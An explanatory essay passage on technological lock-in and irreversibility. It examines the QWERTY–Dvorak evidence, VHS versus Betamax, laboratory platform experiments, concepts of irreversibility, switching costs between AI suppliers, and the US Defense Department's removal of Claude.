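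They compare the two technologies to two sites where firms benefit from having other firms nearby. Every firm would prefer to arrive late, so neither site would attract its first firm without an incentive. A landowner can offer low rents to the first arrivals, or even pay them to come, and recover the money from later ones. The better site creates more wealth in total, so its owner can afford to outbid the other owner. The owner of a patent or copyright can do the same for a better technology by pricing below cost, as described earlier, or by investing in its brand.

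This argument is weaker for something like a railway gauge, because nobody can charge others for using it. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that theory cannot show how common avoidable mistakes are, so the dispute depends on historical cases.

### The Dvorak keyboard

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival to the QWERTY layout in 1936. His own studies found that students learned it faster, but the studies compared students of different ages, in different schools, taking different tests. The best-known evidence came from a US Navy trial in 1944. David's 1985 essay repeated the claim that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

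In the trial described in Reason's article, fourteen Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak layout for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75 percent increase. Eighteen other typists trained further on QWERTY, and their speed rose 28 percent from 29 words a minute.

The two groups may not have been comparable. The report did not explain how the Navy chose the typists, and it gave intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. Those scores suggest that the Dvorak typists had been typing well below their ability, so they might have improved a lot with any training.

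The trial also measured progress differently in the two groups. For the Dvorak typists, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which left out some of their early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that without the averaging at the start, the QWERTY group's measured gain would have been around 15 words a minute instead of 8, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. Dvorak would still be ahead, but by much less, and the groups might have differed from the start.

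Dvorak also had a financial interest in the result. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak conducted the Navy trial himself.

Strong ran his own trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering whether the US government should change keyboards. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who were also trying to get faster. The QWERTY group improved more quickly, so Strong concluded that retraining on Dvorak would never pay for itself.

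Strong's trial had a better comparison group, but it was small and tested only experienced QWERTY typists. It could show that retraining them was a bad investment, but not which layout was better for a beginner. Liebowitz and Margolis also examine the Navy trial much more critically than Strong's, in which they report no flaws.

Other studies found that retraining was slow. After 104 hours of training, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. Typists at Oregon State University had regained up to 97.6 percent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours of training on Dvorak. Neither study gave a comparison group more training on QWERTY, so the small gain at Western Electric could have come from practice.

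Puffert reports two estimates of Dvorak's long-run advantage over QWERTY. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient. If retraining takes 100 hours and a typist types 1,000 hours a year, a 2 percent advantage would take about five years to make up the lost time, and a 10 percent advantage would take about a year. QWERTY could therefore be somewhat worse than Dvorak and still not be worth replacing for many people who already use it.

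### Was QWERTY ever the better keyboard?

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the machine it was designed for. Sholes reduced jamming by assigning neighbouring type bars only to letters that rarely occur together in English.

One reported test used Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. A typist copying the book would strike neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

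This is good evidence that QWERTY's layout was not arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why people kept it after jamming stopped being a problem. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that QWERTY won because its competitors were no better. They found newspaper reports of fast typing on other keyboards, including an 1889 demonstration in which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph.

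Those reports refute the popular story that QWERTY triumphed because of a single typing contest in 1888. David instead argued that QWERTY won because schools and manuals taught touch typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert says they give no evidence that makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. The evidence for Dvorak is clearly weak, but how QWERTY won is less clear.

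### VHS and Betamax

Arthur used video recorders to illustrate how an early lead can grow, and suggested that if Betamax was technically superior, the market might have chosen the worse format. Liebowitz and Margolis show that Betamax had the early lead. Sony launched it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years.

The main technical difference was the size of the cassette. Sony chose one the size of a paperback, which at first held an hour of recording. JVC, the company behind VHS, chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for most films. When Sony increased its recording time to two hours, the American company RCA asked for a VHS machine that could record a whole football game. Within six weeks, JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had one that recorded for four hours.

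RCA began selling VHS recorders in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by mid-1979 its lead was more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. *Consumer Reports* tested picture quality four times. It preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the other test.

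This is strong evidence against the claim that buyers were stuck with a worse format. It also shows that a better-suited product can overcome a two-year lead, at least in a young market where most customers have yet to buy.

The market may still have been path dependent. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. The video rental market, which Arthur emphasised, developed only after VHS was well ahead, but it helps explain why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax. Puffert suggests that a temporary difference in recording time may have had a lasting effect. Liebowitz replies that the advantage was permanent, because a larger cassette allows a better picture for any given recording time.

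### Nuclear reactors and pest control

The economist Robin Cowan studied light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant and became the dominant design for civilian nuclear power. In Puffert's account of the study, engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors. During the Cold War, the United States considered it more important to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly than to find the most efficient design. Engineers then gained experience with light-water reactors, which made these reactors the sensible choice for later power stations. Cowan argued that there were scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

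That last claim is difficult to test because nobody developed the other designs to the same extent. Liebowitz and Margolis make this objection to a similar claim about electric cars. They argue that such claims depend on knowing what people would have learned from research they never did, so evidence can neither prove nor disprove them. This objection still leaves open whether the technology people chose was the best.

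Cowan also modelled how such a mistake could happen. Each trial of a technology improves it and gives people a better idea of its merits. If the better technology has a few disappointing early trials, people may abandon it before they discover its potential. A planner could pay for more trials, but an individual buyer has little reason to experiment for the benefit of later buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be an avoidable mistake in principle. However, the reactor case is poor evidence that markets make such mistakes, because political priorities drove the original choice.

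Pest control is a more straightforward example of a coordination problem. Farmers can use predatory insects to eat pests, but pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields may kill the predators. Cowan and Philip Gunby found that a group of neighbouring farms may have to switch methods together, and that the difficulty of persuading everyone often prevents this. Farmers do sometimes abandon pesticides, for example when pests become resistant to them.

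### David's replies

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accuses the critics of circular reasoning. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David replies that her question assumes what it is meant to prove, that a market would correct any failure.

McCloskey's question is still useful. A company that size could buy matching machines for all its typists, so the lack of Dvorak keyboards elsewhere would matter less. Its failure to switch would suggest that the gain was small compared with the cost of retraining. But that would not rule out a benefit to typists in general, because, as David noted in 1985, employers have little incentive to pay for retraining.

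David's charge of circularity applies more strongly to the definition of an avoidable mistake. If every obstacle to a change counts as a cost, almost any technology that survives can be called efficient. To show that a mistake was avoidable, an observer would have to find a change that nobody made, even though it was known to be worthwhile and somebody could have organised it at a reasonable cost. The definition is useful for deciding whether a government should intervene, since an intervention that costs more than it gains is a bad idea, but it is less useful for measuring how much people have lost because of earlier choices.

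The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David points out that economic theory does not guarantee that the best technology will win when network effects or learning are important, so he thinks people who believe the market chose well should have to show it. He is right that theory does not settle the matter in the critics' favour, but it does not show that a particular market chose badly either. To measure a loss, researchers would have to model how the economy would have developed with the other technology, which he accepts is very difficult.

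David also argues that a loss can build up through repairs. Suppose a company can repair an old computer system for 20 or replace it for 100. If each repair seems likely to be the last, the company will keep repairing the system, and after ten repairs it will have spent 200. If it compares only the next repair with replacement, it leaves out the money it has already spent on keeping the original system. His example is the millennium bug, the failure of older software to handle dates after 1999, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix.

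*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) separates path dependence from inefficiency. It defines a path-dependent process as one whose own history affects the probabilities of its long-run outcomes. Those outcomes may all be efficient, so even if QWERTY is a good keyboard, its success may still have depended on history.

*The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) treats such replies as a retreat. According to the paper, David and others now claim that the theory needs no empirical support, that market failure was never an important part of it, and that nobody should have taken the original evidence literally. Yet David and the others still think the theory should influence policy.

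The complaint about empirical support is too strong, because David's 2000 paper treats the importance of path dependence in the economy as a question for empirical research. The complaint about market failure is fairer, because David's 1985 essay asserted that the typewriter industry had standardised on the wrong system and relied on the Navy's figures to make the alternative look much better.

### Testing lock-in in the laboratory

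Experimenters can avoid some of these historical problems by deciding in advance which option is worse. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms, and their earnings depended partly on what others chose. Sometimes only the inferior platform was available at first. They report, in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs.

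Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes later work by Hossain, Morgan and Dylan Minor on markets of four or eight players. Players converged on one platform even when the two were identical. Morgan, Hossain and Minor (2011) found that when the platforms differed mainly in quality, the market always settled on the more efficient one, even where both could have survived in theory.

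Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform selection in the lab*, reproduced the 2009 result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. A hypothetical two-player game shows why this is surprising. Each player earns 10 if both use the better platform and 6 if both use the worse one. If they choose different platforms, the player on the better platform earns 5 and the other earns 6.

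If that last payoff rises from 6 to 8, each player should still join the other on whichever platform the other chooses, and the worst possible result of each choice stays the same. But a player who stays on the worse platform while the other uses the better one now gives up 2 instead of 4. Heggedal and Helland found that changes that didn't alter players' best choices could still make coordination fail. They also found that groups did worse when the inferior platform started with a monopoly, contrary to the earlier experiments.

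*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) reports another experiment, which tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model. In that model, players cannot reverse a move and do not know how much others value it. The results generally supported the model. Players responded strongly to what others had done, but were more reluctant to move first than the model predicted.

These experiments show that small groups can often escape an inferior platform, though not under all conditions. They are weaker evidence about technologies that take months to learn or require new equipment. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, cited the 2009 result as a reason to abandon the QWERTY theory, but made an exception for languages because switching languages is truly hard.

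### When users are trapped and when they prefer to stay

The cost of reversing a choice does not depend on whether the choice was a mistake. A power company would pay the same amount to replace a light-water reactor whether or not another design would have been better originally. But a claim that users are trapped against their interests requires evidence that they would gain from switching even after paying the costs.

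One way to test for lock-in is to see whether people switch when an obstacle to switching disappears. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* notes that Windows, iOS and Android all offer the Dvorak layout. People can therefore use it on their own devices without persuading employers or typing schools to change, but most still use QWERTY. This suggests that a lack of coordination is not the main reason they stay with it. It doesn't prove that QWERTY is better, because switching would mean relearning how to type.

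Britain's small coal wagons are stronger evidence that a market can get stuck, because they disappeared once nationalisation ended their divided ownership. Puffert thinks they may qualify as an avoidable mistake even by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition. That depends on whether the savings from larger wagons would have justified the cost of changing the wagons' ownership and regulation earlier, which nobody has calculated.

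## How lock-in differs from irreversibility

Lock-in concerns why users stay with a technology, whereas irreversibility concerns whether anyone can restore what was there before. Britain's railways were locked into small coal wagons for decades, but the choice was reversible, and the wagons disappeared once the state owned both the railways and the mines. A change can also be irreversible without lock-in. Extinction cannot be undone, for example, but it does not involve users who keep a technology because switching costs too much.

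*Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) gives two common definitions of lock-in. One is based on feedback, where each adoption makes the next more likely until the outcome becomes inflexible. The other is based on incontestability, where one technology is so prevalent that no competitor can challenge it. Neither definition requires lock-in to be permanent, and Cantner and Vannuccini conclude that it is transitory. New technologies keep arriving, whereas the basic urn model represents technologies with a fixed set of colours. Buyers also differ, so some may adopt a product that the majority ignores, and somebody may organise enough of them to reach a critical mass.

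Lock-in can end and still leave a permanent change behind. If everyone stopped typing and dictated to their computers instead, QWERTY would no longer be locked in, but this would not bring back typists trained on the "Ideal" layout or clerks who could write a hundred letters a day by hand.

### What a claim of irreversibility has to specify

In a literal sense, every event is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if the government later removes the road. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, uses this example to show that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. A useful claim of irreversibility has to specify who would restore what, at what cost and by when.

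"Irreversibility" means different things in different fields. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost. By that standard, buying an office computer is partly irreversible because its resale price is well below its purchase price, even though the office can stop using it at any time.

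Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues found in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2025) that environmental researchers, too, often use the term to make a value judgment as well as to describe. People tend to call a loss irreversible when they think it matters. Sunstein points out that an irreversible loss can be unimportant, such as that of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but hardly justifies special precautions.

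In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on how much people value function relative to strict identity. A replica of the Eiffel Tower could do everything the original does, but people who value the original would still have lost it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) accordingly counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever can be done is not enough.

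A company that wants to be able to work without a tool usually cares only whether the work can be done. It needs people who can do it, but they don't have to be the same people as before, and it may never use them. Regaining the option to work without the tool is often much cheaper than restoring the company to its earlier state.

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that irreversibility is always relative to a particular party. In their definition, the effects of the change must be likely to last for at least that party's lifetime, and the party must neither have the means to undo them nor be able to acquire those means. The party must also have reason to think that it has lost something without a substitute, or that the change has created something without a functional equivalent.

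Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible if the affected group cannot undo it but humanity as a whole could, and universally irreversible if even a joint effort by all of humanity would fail. They give the example of the 99-year land leases that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors. A farmer who loses land to such a lease cannot expect to outlive it, though the country can expect to outlast it.

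Verbruggen describes degrees of reversibility that run from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. What it takes to undo something can also change over time. Complete restoration is a poor test of reversibility because the last part of the work is often the hardest. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, compares restoration to cleaning spilled flour off a floor. If each minute of sweeping removed half of the remaining flour, ten minutes would remove 99.9 percent, but no amount of sweeping would remove it all.

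Whether a change is practically reversible depends on how much time is allowed. A felled forest may grow back, but not soon enough for the people who depended on it. A claim about a business also needs a time limit. "The office cannot go back to handwriting" is too vague to check, but "The office could not hire and train enough clerks within six months for less than a year's wages" can be investigated.

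### Four obstacles to going back

People may fail to restore an earlier state for very different reasons. In the table, the costs and gains are present values.

| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows a way to do it | No available action would work at any price | A new discovery, if anything |
| Nobody has the means | Going back costs 60, and the most anyone could raise is 40 | More money or a cheaper method |
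| Nobody is willing to pay | Going back costs 60, and those who could pay would gain 50 | Higher stakes, or a payment from others who would gain |
| People cannot coordinate | Ten users would each pay 6 and gain 10, but only if all ten act | An organiser, a date or a binding rule |

Only the obstacle in the top row makes a change strictly irreversible. Any of the others can make a change practically irreversible if the obstacle lasts long enough. If nobody is willing to pay to go back, it may be because going back isn't worth the cost to anyone, or because the people who would benefit aren't the ones who would have to pay. Compensation can solve the problem only in the second case.

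The extinction of a species is irreversible if people value the species itself and cannot recreate it. If they value only its role in the ecosystem, they may be able to replace it. Pols and Romijn imagine that the Javan rhinoceros dies out and another large herbivore takes over its role. People who valued the rhinoceros for its own sake would still have suffered an irreversible loss.

Published knowledge is irreversible in a different way, because the change created something instead of destroying it. Once enough people have copies of a discovery, nobody can make it secret again, though they may still be able to stop using it. Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons and inspect the factories that made them, but engineers will still know how to build more. *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* notes that irreversibility is among the least studied concepts in the literature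 on nuclear disarmament. Irreversibility is a goal in this case, since disarmament is worth more if no country can easily undo it. But as long as the knowledge survives, governments can at most make rearmament slow, expensive and easy to detect.

In the 1890s, the obstacle to changing a keyboard layout was largely a lack of coordination between offices and typists, which an organiser might have helped to overcome. The obstacle now is mainly that few people expect to gain enough from a new layout to justify relearning how to type, so an organiser would make little difference.

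How reversible a coal power station is depends on what people want to undo. Closing one early is fairly easy, since the obstacle is a cost that the German government proved willing to pay in its 2020 auction. The station's past emissions are close to irreversible, because closure does not remove the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere and removing it would be very expensive. If a station emits 4 million tonnes a year and removing a tonne from the air costs 500 dollars, undoing a single year's emissions would cost 2 billion dollars.

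A vanished craft is the hardest of these cases to classify, because whether it can be recovered depends largely on what has survived. If detailed instructions and examples of the finished work remain, determined people may be able to relearn it by trial and error. If only the practitioners knew how to do the work, that knowledge may be gone. Pols and Romijn regard the death of a language with its last speaker as universally irreversible. After a craft is lost, people might still invent another way to make equally good products, but that would not bring back the craft itself.

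### Technologies that stay because they are better

Some changes persist because nobody wants to undo them. In *Irreversibilities in climate action*, Wilson (2025) labels charts showing renewable energy and electric cars in Norway reaching cost parity with their rivals "Irreversibility (obvs)". Drivers who would choose an electric car over a petrol car at the same price are using the car they prefer, so they are not locked in. They might go back if petrol cars became better or cheaper.

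One way to tell lock-in from preference is to ask whether users would move to the alternative if they could all switch together, immediately and for free. If they would, they stay because switching is slow, expensive or hard to coordinate.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a company should give a task to AI instead of a person. The company chooses whichever costs less, including an allowance for risk. Suppose a person costs 100 a year plus 10 for the risk of mistakes, and AI costs 70 plus 30 for risk. The total is 110 for the person and 100 for AI, so the company chooses AI.

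If AI's costs then only fall and the person's stay the same, the task never returns to the person. Banerjee and Singh call this result "Irreversibility of Automation". It follows directly from the assumption about costs. It also requires the constraints on the organisation to stay the same, so a new law that reserved the task for people could reverse the automation.

The result also assumes that switching costs are negligible, which means that the company is not locked in. If the price of AI rose by 15, the total cost of using it would be 115, and the company would immediately go back to employing a person for 110. But if the company first had to spend 50 on hiring and training, it would need ten years to recover that money from savings of 5 a year, even without interest, and it might well keep using AI. The company would then be locked in, whereas in Banerjee and Singh's version it uses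 AI simply because AI costs less than a person.

The distinction becomes harder to draw when a technology improves because people use it. Cantner and Vannuccini examine this with a model from evolutionary biology known as replicator dynamics, in which a technology's market share s changes at the rate

λ·s·(f − f̄).

Here f is the technology's merit, f̄ is the market's average merit, weighted by share, and λ is how quickly buyers respond to the difference. If merit never changes, the best technology eventually takes the whole market. In an extended version by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, merit can improve at a rate of γ·f·s, which favours technologies with a large share, or γ·f·(1 − s), which favours those with a small share. In both cases, γ sets the general pace of improvement.

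Suppose the leader has a merit of 10 and 90 percent of the market, its rival has a merit of 8 and 10 percent, and γ is 0.1. If a large share makes improvement easier, the leader's merit initially rises by 0.9 per period and the rival's by only 0.08, so the gap widens. If a small share makes it easier, the leader gains 0.1 and the rival 0.72, so the rival starts to catch up. Continued improvement can therefore strengthen or undermine a technology's position, depending on which competitor can improve more easily.

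When a large share helps a technology improve, users might stay with the leader even if they could switch for free, because it is better. But it may be better only because they have been using it. In Arthur's market of identical buyers, after 100 adoptions technology A is worth 20 to the next buyer and the undeveloped B is worth only 4, so no individual would choose B. Ignoring interest, the next 161 buyers would get the same total from either technology, and any larger number would do better as a group if they all chose B.

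A technology can therefore be the best choice for each user while the group is locked in to it. To tell whether the group is locked in, one has to know how good the alternative would become with more use, as well as how good it is now. For many real technologies nobody knows this, which was also the difficulty with the claim that other nuclear reactors might have been better than light-water ones.

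### Does a prohibitive cost amount to irreversibility?

If nobody is ever going to pay to undo a change, it may seem pedantic to insist that somebody could. The argument for treating a prohibitive cost as irreversibility goes like this:

1. When people decide whether to adopt a technology, the ability to undo the decision matters only if somebody would use it should things go badly.
2. Nobody will undo the decision if that would cost them more than the harm it would prevent.
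3. So a high enough cost has the same effect on the decision as impossibility.

Suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 30 percent chance of turning out harmful. If it is harmful, people can bear the harm or pay to undo the adoption before the harm occurs. The table gives the expected value of adopting the technology.

| Cost of undoing the adoption | If the possible harm is 300 | If the possible harm is 1,000 |
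|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 400 | −20 | −50 |
| Undoing it is impossible | −20 | −230 |

The argument works when the harm is 300, because nobody would spend 400 to avoid it, so a cost of 400 is no better than impossibility. When the harm is 1,000, people would pay the 400, and being able to do so leaves them 600 better off. Whether a cost is prohibitive therefore depends on the size of the harm, which people can misjudge and which can change.

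American rubber production during the Second World War is an example of such a change. In early 1942, Japan seized the parts of South-East Asia that supplied about 90 percent of the natural rubber used in the United States. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but it was more expensive, and American factories had made less than 10,000 tons of it in 1941. The government spent around $700 million on about fifty plants, and in 1944 output exceeded 700,000 tons. No company would have paid for this in peacetime, when natural rubber was cheap.

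The conversion still took about two years, during which the country relied on its stockpile and on rationing, including petrol rationing to save tyres. More money could not have produced the factories overnight, so without the stockpile the same programme might have come too late. The programme also had a known alternative to expand and a government with the authority to organise the work. Its success shows that a cost nobody will pay in normal times may not stop a society from converting in an emergency, though one case does not show that societies can usually do so.

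The argument's opening premise is also too strong, because an option can be valuable even if nobody uses it. A customer who can leave a supplier at a cost of 400 will do so if the supplier overcharges by more than that. This threat limits the price even if the customer never leaves. If leaving were impossible, the only limit would be what the customer could afford.

The argument also does not cover every kind of loss. Sunstein separates the value of keeping options open from the loss of unique things, which people do not value on the same scale as money. *Irreversible loss* (2022) similarly distinguishes the prudent wish to preserve options from reasons to care about the things themselves and from possible duties to future generations. When something unique is lost, comparing the cost of restoring it with the financial harm leaves out much of what people object to.

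Anyone claiming practical irreversibility should therefore state how bad the harm could get before someone would pay to reverse the change, and how long the reversal would take. The claim is strongest when the damage would be complete before any reversal could finish, or when the people who could pay for it would not suffer the harm.

When reversing a decision could be expensive, it can be worth spending money in advance to make reversal cheaper. In the table, reducing the cost of undoing from 400 to 50 raises the expected value by 75 if the possible harm is 300, and by 105 if it is 1,000, so people should be willing to pay up to those amounts for the reduction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the example of whether to log a redwood forest. Fisher later set out the conditions under which the reversible option deserves this extra value: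 future costs and benefits must be uncertain, people must expect to learn more, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible.

Sunstein adds that caution can be irreversible too. Money spent on reducing emissions is a sunk cost, and replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power may create other lasting risks. A company that rejects a useful technology cannot later recover the benefits it missed. Irreversibility on one side is therefore only a reason to compare the losses on both sides.

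### How lock-in can become irreversible

Lock-in can become strictly irreversible if the alternative disappears. While everyone uses the dominant technology, nobody has much reason to maintain the others, so factories close and practitioners retire. Suppose a society needs 320 people who know an old craft, and each practitioner, including the newly trained, can train one other person a year. Reaching 320 would take four years starting from 20 practitioners, but just over eight starting from one. Once the last practitioner has died without leaving usable records, no amount of money will bring the craft back.

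In this example, losing 19 of the 20 practitioners only doubles the time needed, but losing the last one makes recovery impossible. A gradual rise in the difficulty of reversal may therefore give little warning of when reversal will become impossible. A small group can also preserve the option of reversal for everyone. In the earlier model of fading skill, by contrast, people can always relearn from nothing, so the skill is never permanently lost.

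Lock-in can also become irreversible if the alternative survives but nobody is left who could bring it back. The southern railways changed gauge through a cartel, and Sweden changed sides of the road through a state that could bind every driver. If such a body loses its authority, money or expertise, people may all want to change but have no way to organise it. Usually they can build a replacement, so the change is slower and more expensive but still possible. The lock-in is strictly irreversible only if they can no longer create any body that could do the job, a possibility some writers raise about advanced AI.

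A smaller group can lose this ability much sooner. Pols and Romijn point out that an irreversible harm may leave a community less able to resist or recover from later ones. A village that loses its land to a 99-year lease may also lose the income it would need to challenge the lease in court, and families who leave to find work take their knowledge of local farming with them. The community may no longer exist by the time the lease ends, even if the land is available again.

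## What ties organisations to AI suppliers, and what leaving has required

A company can often send its next request to a different AI model within minutes. It may still need months to leave its supplier, because it has indexed its documents with one model, connected that supplier's software to its own systems, and got its staff used to one product. These are complementary investments, like the programs that kept companies on their mainframes.

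### What a customer has to redo

Suppose an insurance company uses one supplier's AI to help settle claims. To switch suppliers, it might have to redo work at several layers.

| Layer | What the insurer may have to redo |
|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Move data and programs to other computers, and adapt software written for one make of chip or one cloud company's services |
| Model | Redirect requests, adjust the instructions and test the answers |
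| Stored data | Recompute the index that lets the AI search the insurer's documents |
| Agents | Rebuild automated tasks, then grant and check their access rights |
| Memory | Export or recreate what the system has recorded about past work |
| Staff habits | Learn what the new system does well and where it tends to go wrong |

The model is usually the easiest layer to replace. Narayanan and Kapur's July 2026 essay, *Up the Stack*, points out that the leading models perform similarly and that routing software removes most of the work of redirecting requests. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes the software company Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's. Lindy said the move saved it millions of dollars and improved performance on many tasks. A customer still has to test a new model before relying on it, because it may respond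 differently to the same instructions.

An insurer that uses a model over the internet doesn't need to know which chips the model runs on, but one that runs its own models in a rented data centre has more to move if it changes supplier. Cloud companies may charge for moving data out, and they give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. If the insurer has committed to spending 10 million over three years and leaves after spending 4 million, it may still owe the other 6 million.

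Stored data can also tie a customer to a model, though less obviously. Many AI systems make documents searchable using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose the old model gives documents about floods numbers near (0.9, 0.1) and documents about car theft numbers near (0.1, 0.9), while the new model does the reverse. If the insurer embeds a question about floods with the new model but keeps the document embeddings from the old one, the search will return documents about car theft without any error message.

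The engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches had to consider this problem in April 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would shut down an embedding model he used for dozens of clients. OpenAI said later that day that the announcement was a mistake, but he had already started to work out what leaving would involve. He expected weeks of work and a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. The model costs only two cents per million tokens (words or parts of words), so embedding ten million documents of a thousand tokens each would cost about $200. Most of the expense would be for rebuilding and testing the search systems. He had the original documents, so he could do the work without OpenAI's help.

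Agents are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as reading a claim, looking up the policy and drafting a payment. The insurer's agents need access to its records and payment system. Before giving a new supplier's agents the same access, the insurer has to check that they don't misuse it, for example by paying the same claim twice.

An AI system's memory may include conversation history, corrections from staff and notes on how the insurer handles unusual claims. It grows with use, so it can make leaving more expensive each year, as extra software did in the earlier computer example. The memory is easier to take elsewhere if it is stored in the insurer's own database. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes an open-source product from Memori Labs that stores customers' memory this way.

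Staff learn from experience which instructions work and which answers to double-check. Narayanan and Kapur also count the loss of the skills to work without AI among the ties that could benefit suppliers, but this loss ties staff to AI in general, not to one company's product.

### Why suppliers want leaving to be expensive

Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies need switching costs because selling access to models will not be very profitable in the long run. Suppose two companies offer equally good models and each spends 10 to process a batch of requests. If one charges 15, the other can win its customers by charging 14, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox, because just two competing firms are enough to eliminate the profit.

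The industry would then struggle to recover its investment. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest 4 to 8 trillion dollars in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering 4 trillion dollars over five years would take 0.8 trillion in profit a year, which at a 5 percent profit margin requires 16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering 8 trillion would require twice that revenue.

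Switching costs let a supplier charge more than its competitors. Suppose a competitor would do the insurer's work for 100 a year, moving would cost 60, and the insurer plans three years ahead. Ignoring interest, the current supplier can charge up to 120 a year before the insurer would gain by leaving. If moving cost 300, the supplier could charge up to 200 a year.

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to create these costs by selling products and services built on their models. A supplier can offer multi-year contracts, store a customer's documents and working procedures, or bundle AI with office software the customer already uses. They are most concerned about agents sold as "digital workers". An agent that works with every team in a company could learn much that nobody has written down, and the company may be unable to do without the agent unless it can transfer that knowledge. They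 describe Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company.

This is a forecast based on suppliers' incentives and the history of business software, and Narayanan and Kapur note several reasons it could be wrong. Attempts to build marketplaces around AI products have so far created little lock-in. Experienced buyers may insist on being able to move their data and workflows to another supplier, and open standards could make the software that coordinates agents easy to replace. The consultancy paper *Contested Ground* (2025) found that businesses were already using several AI suppliers at once, probably because earlier technologies had made them wary of lock-in. Using several suppliers helps less if each does a different job, since the business may then have to rebuild a whole workflow to replace one.

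### How the US Defense Department removed Claude

The US Defense Department had to remove Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that much of its work had come to depend on. In late 2024, Claude became the first large language model approved for the department's classified networks. The department later demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

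On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

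In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, called swapping one model for another "simple". The connections to other software took more work, and a replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's.

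Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, was probably the hardest system to change. According to a Reuters report in the Air Force Times in March, it relied on many instructions and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would therefore have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

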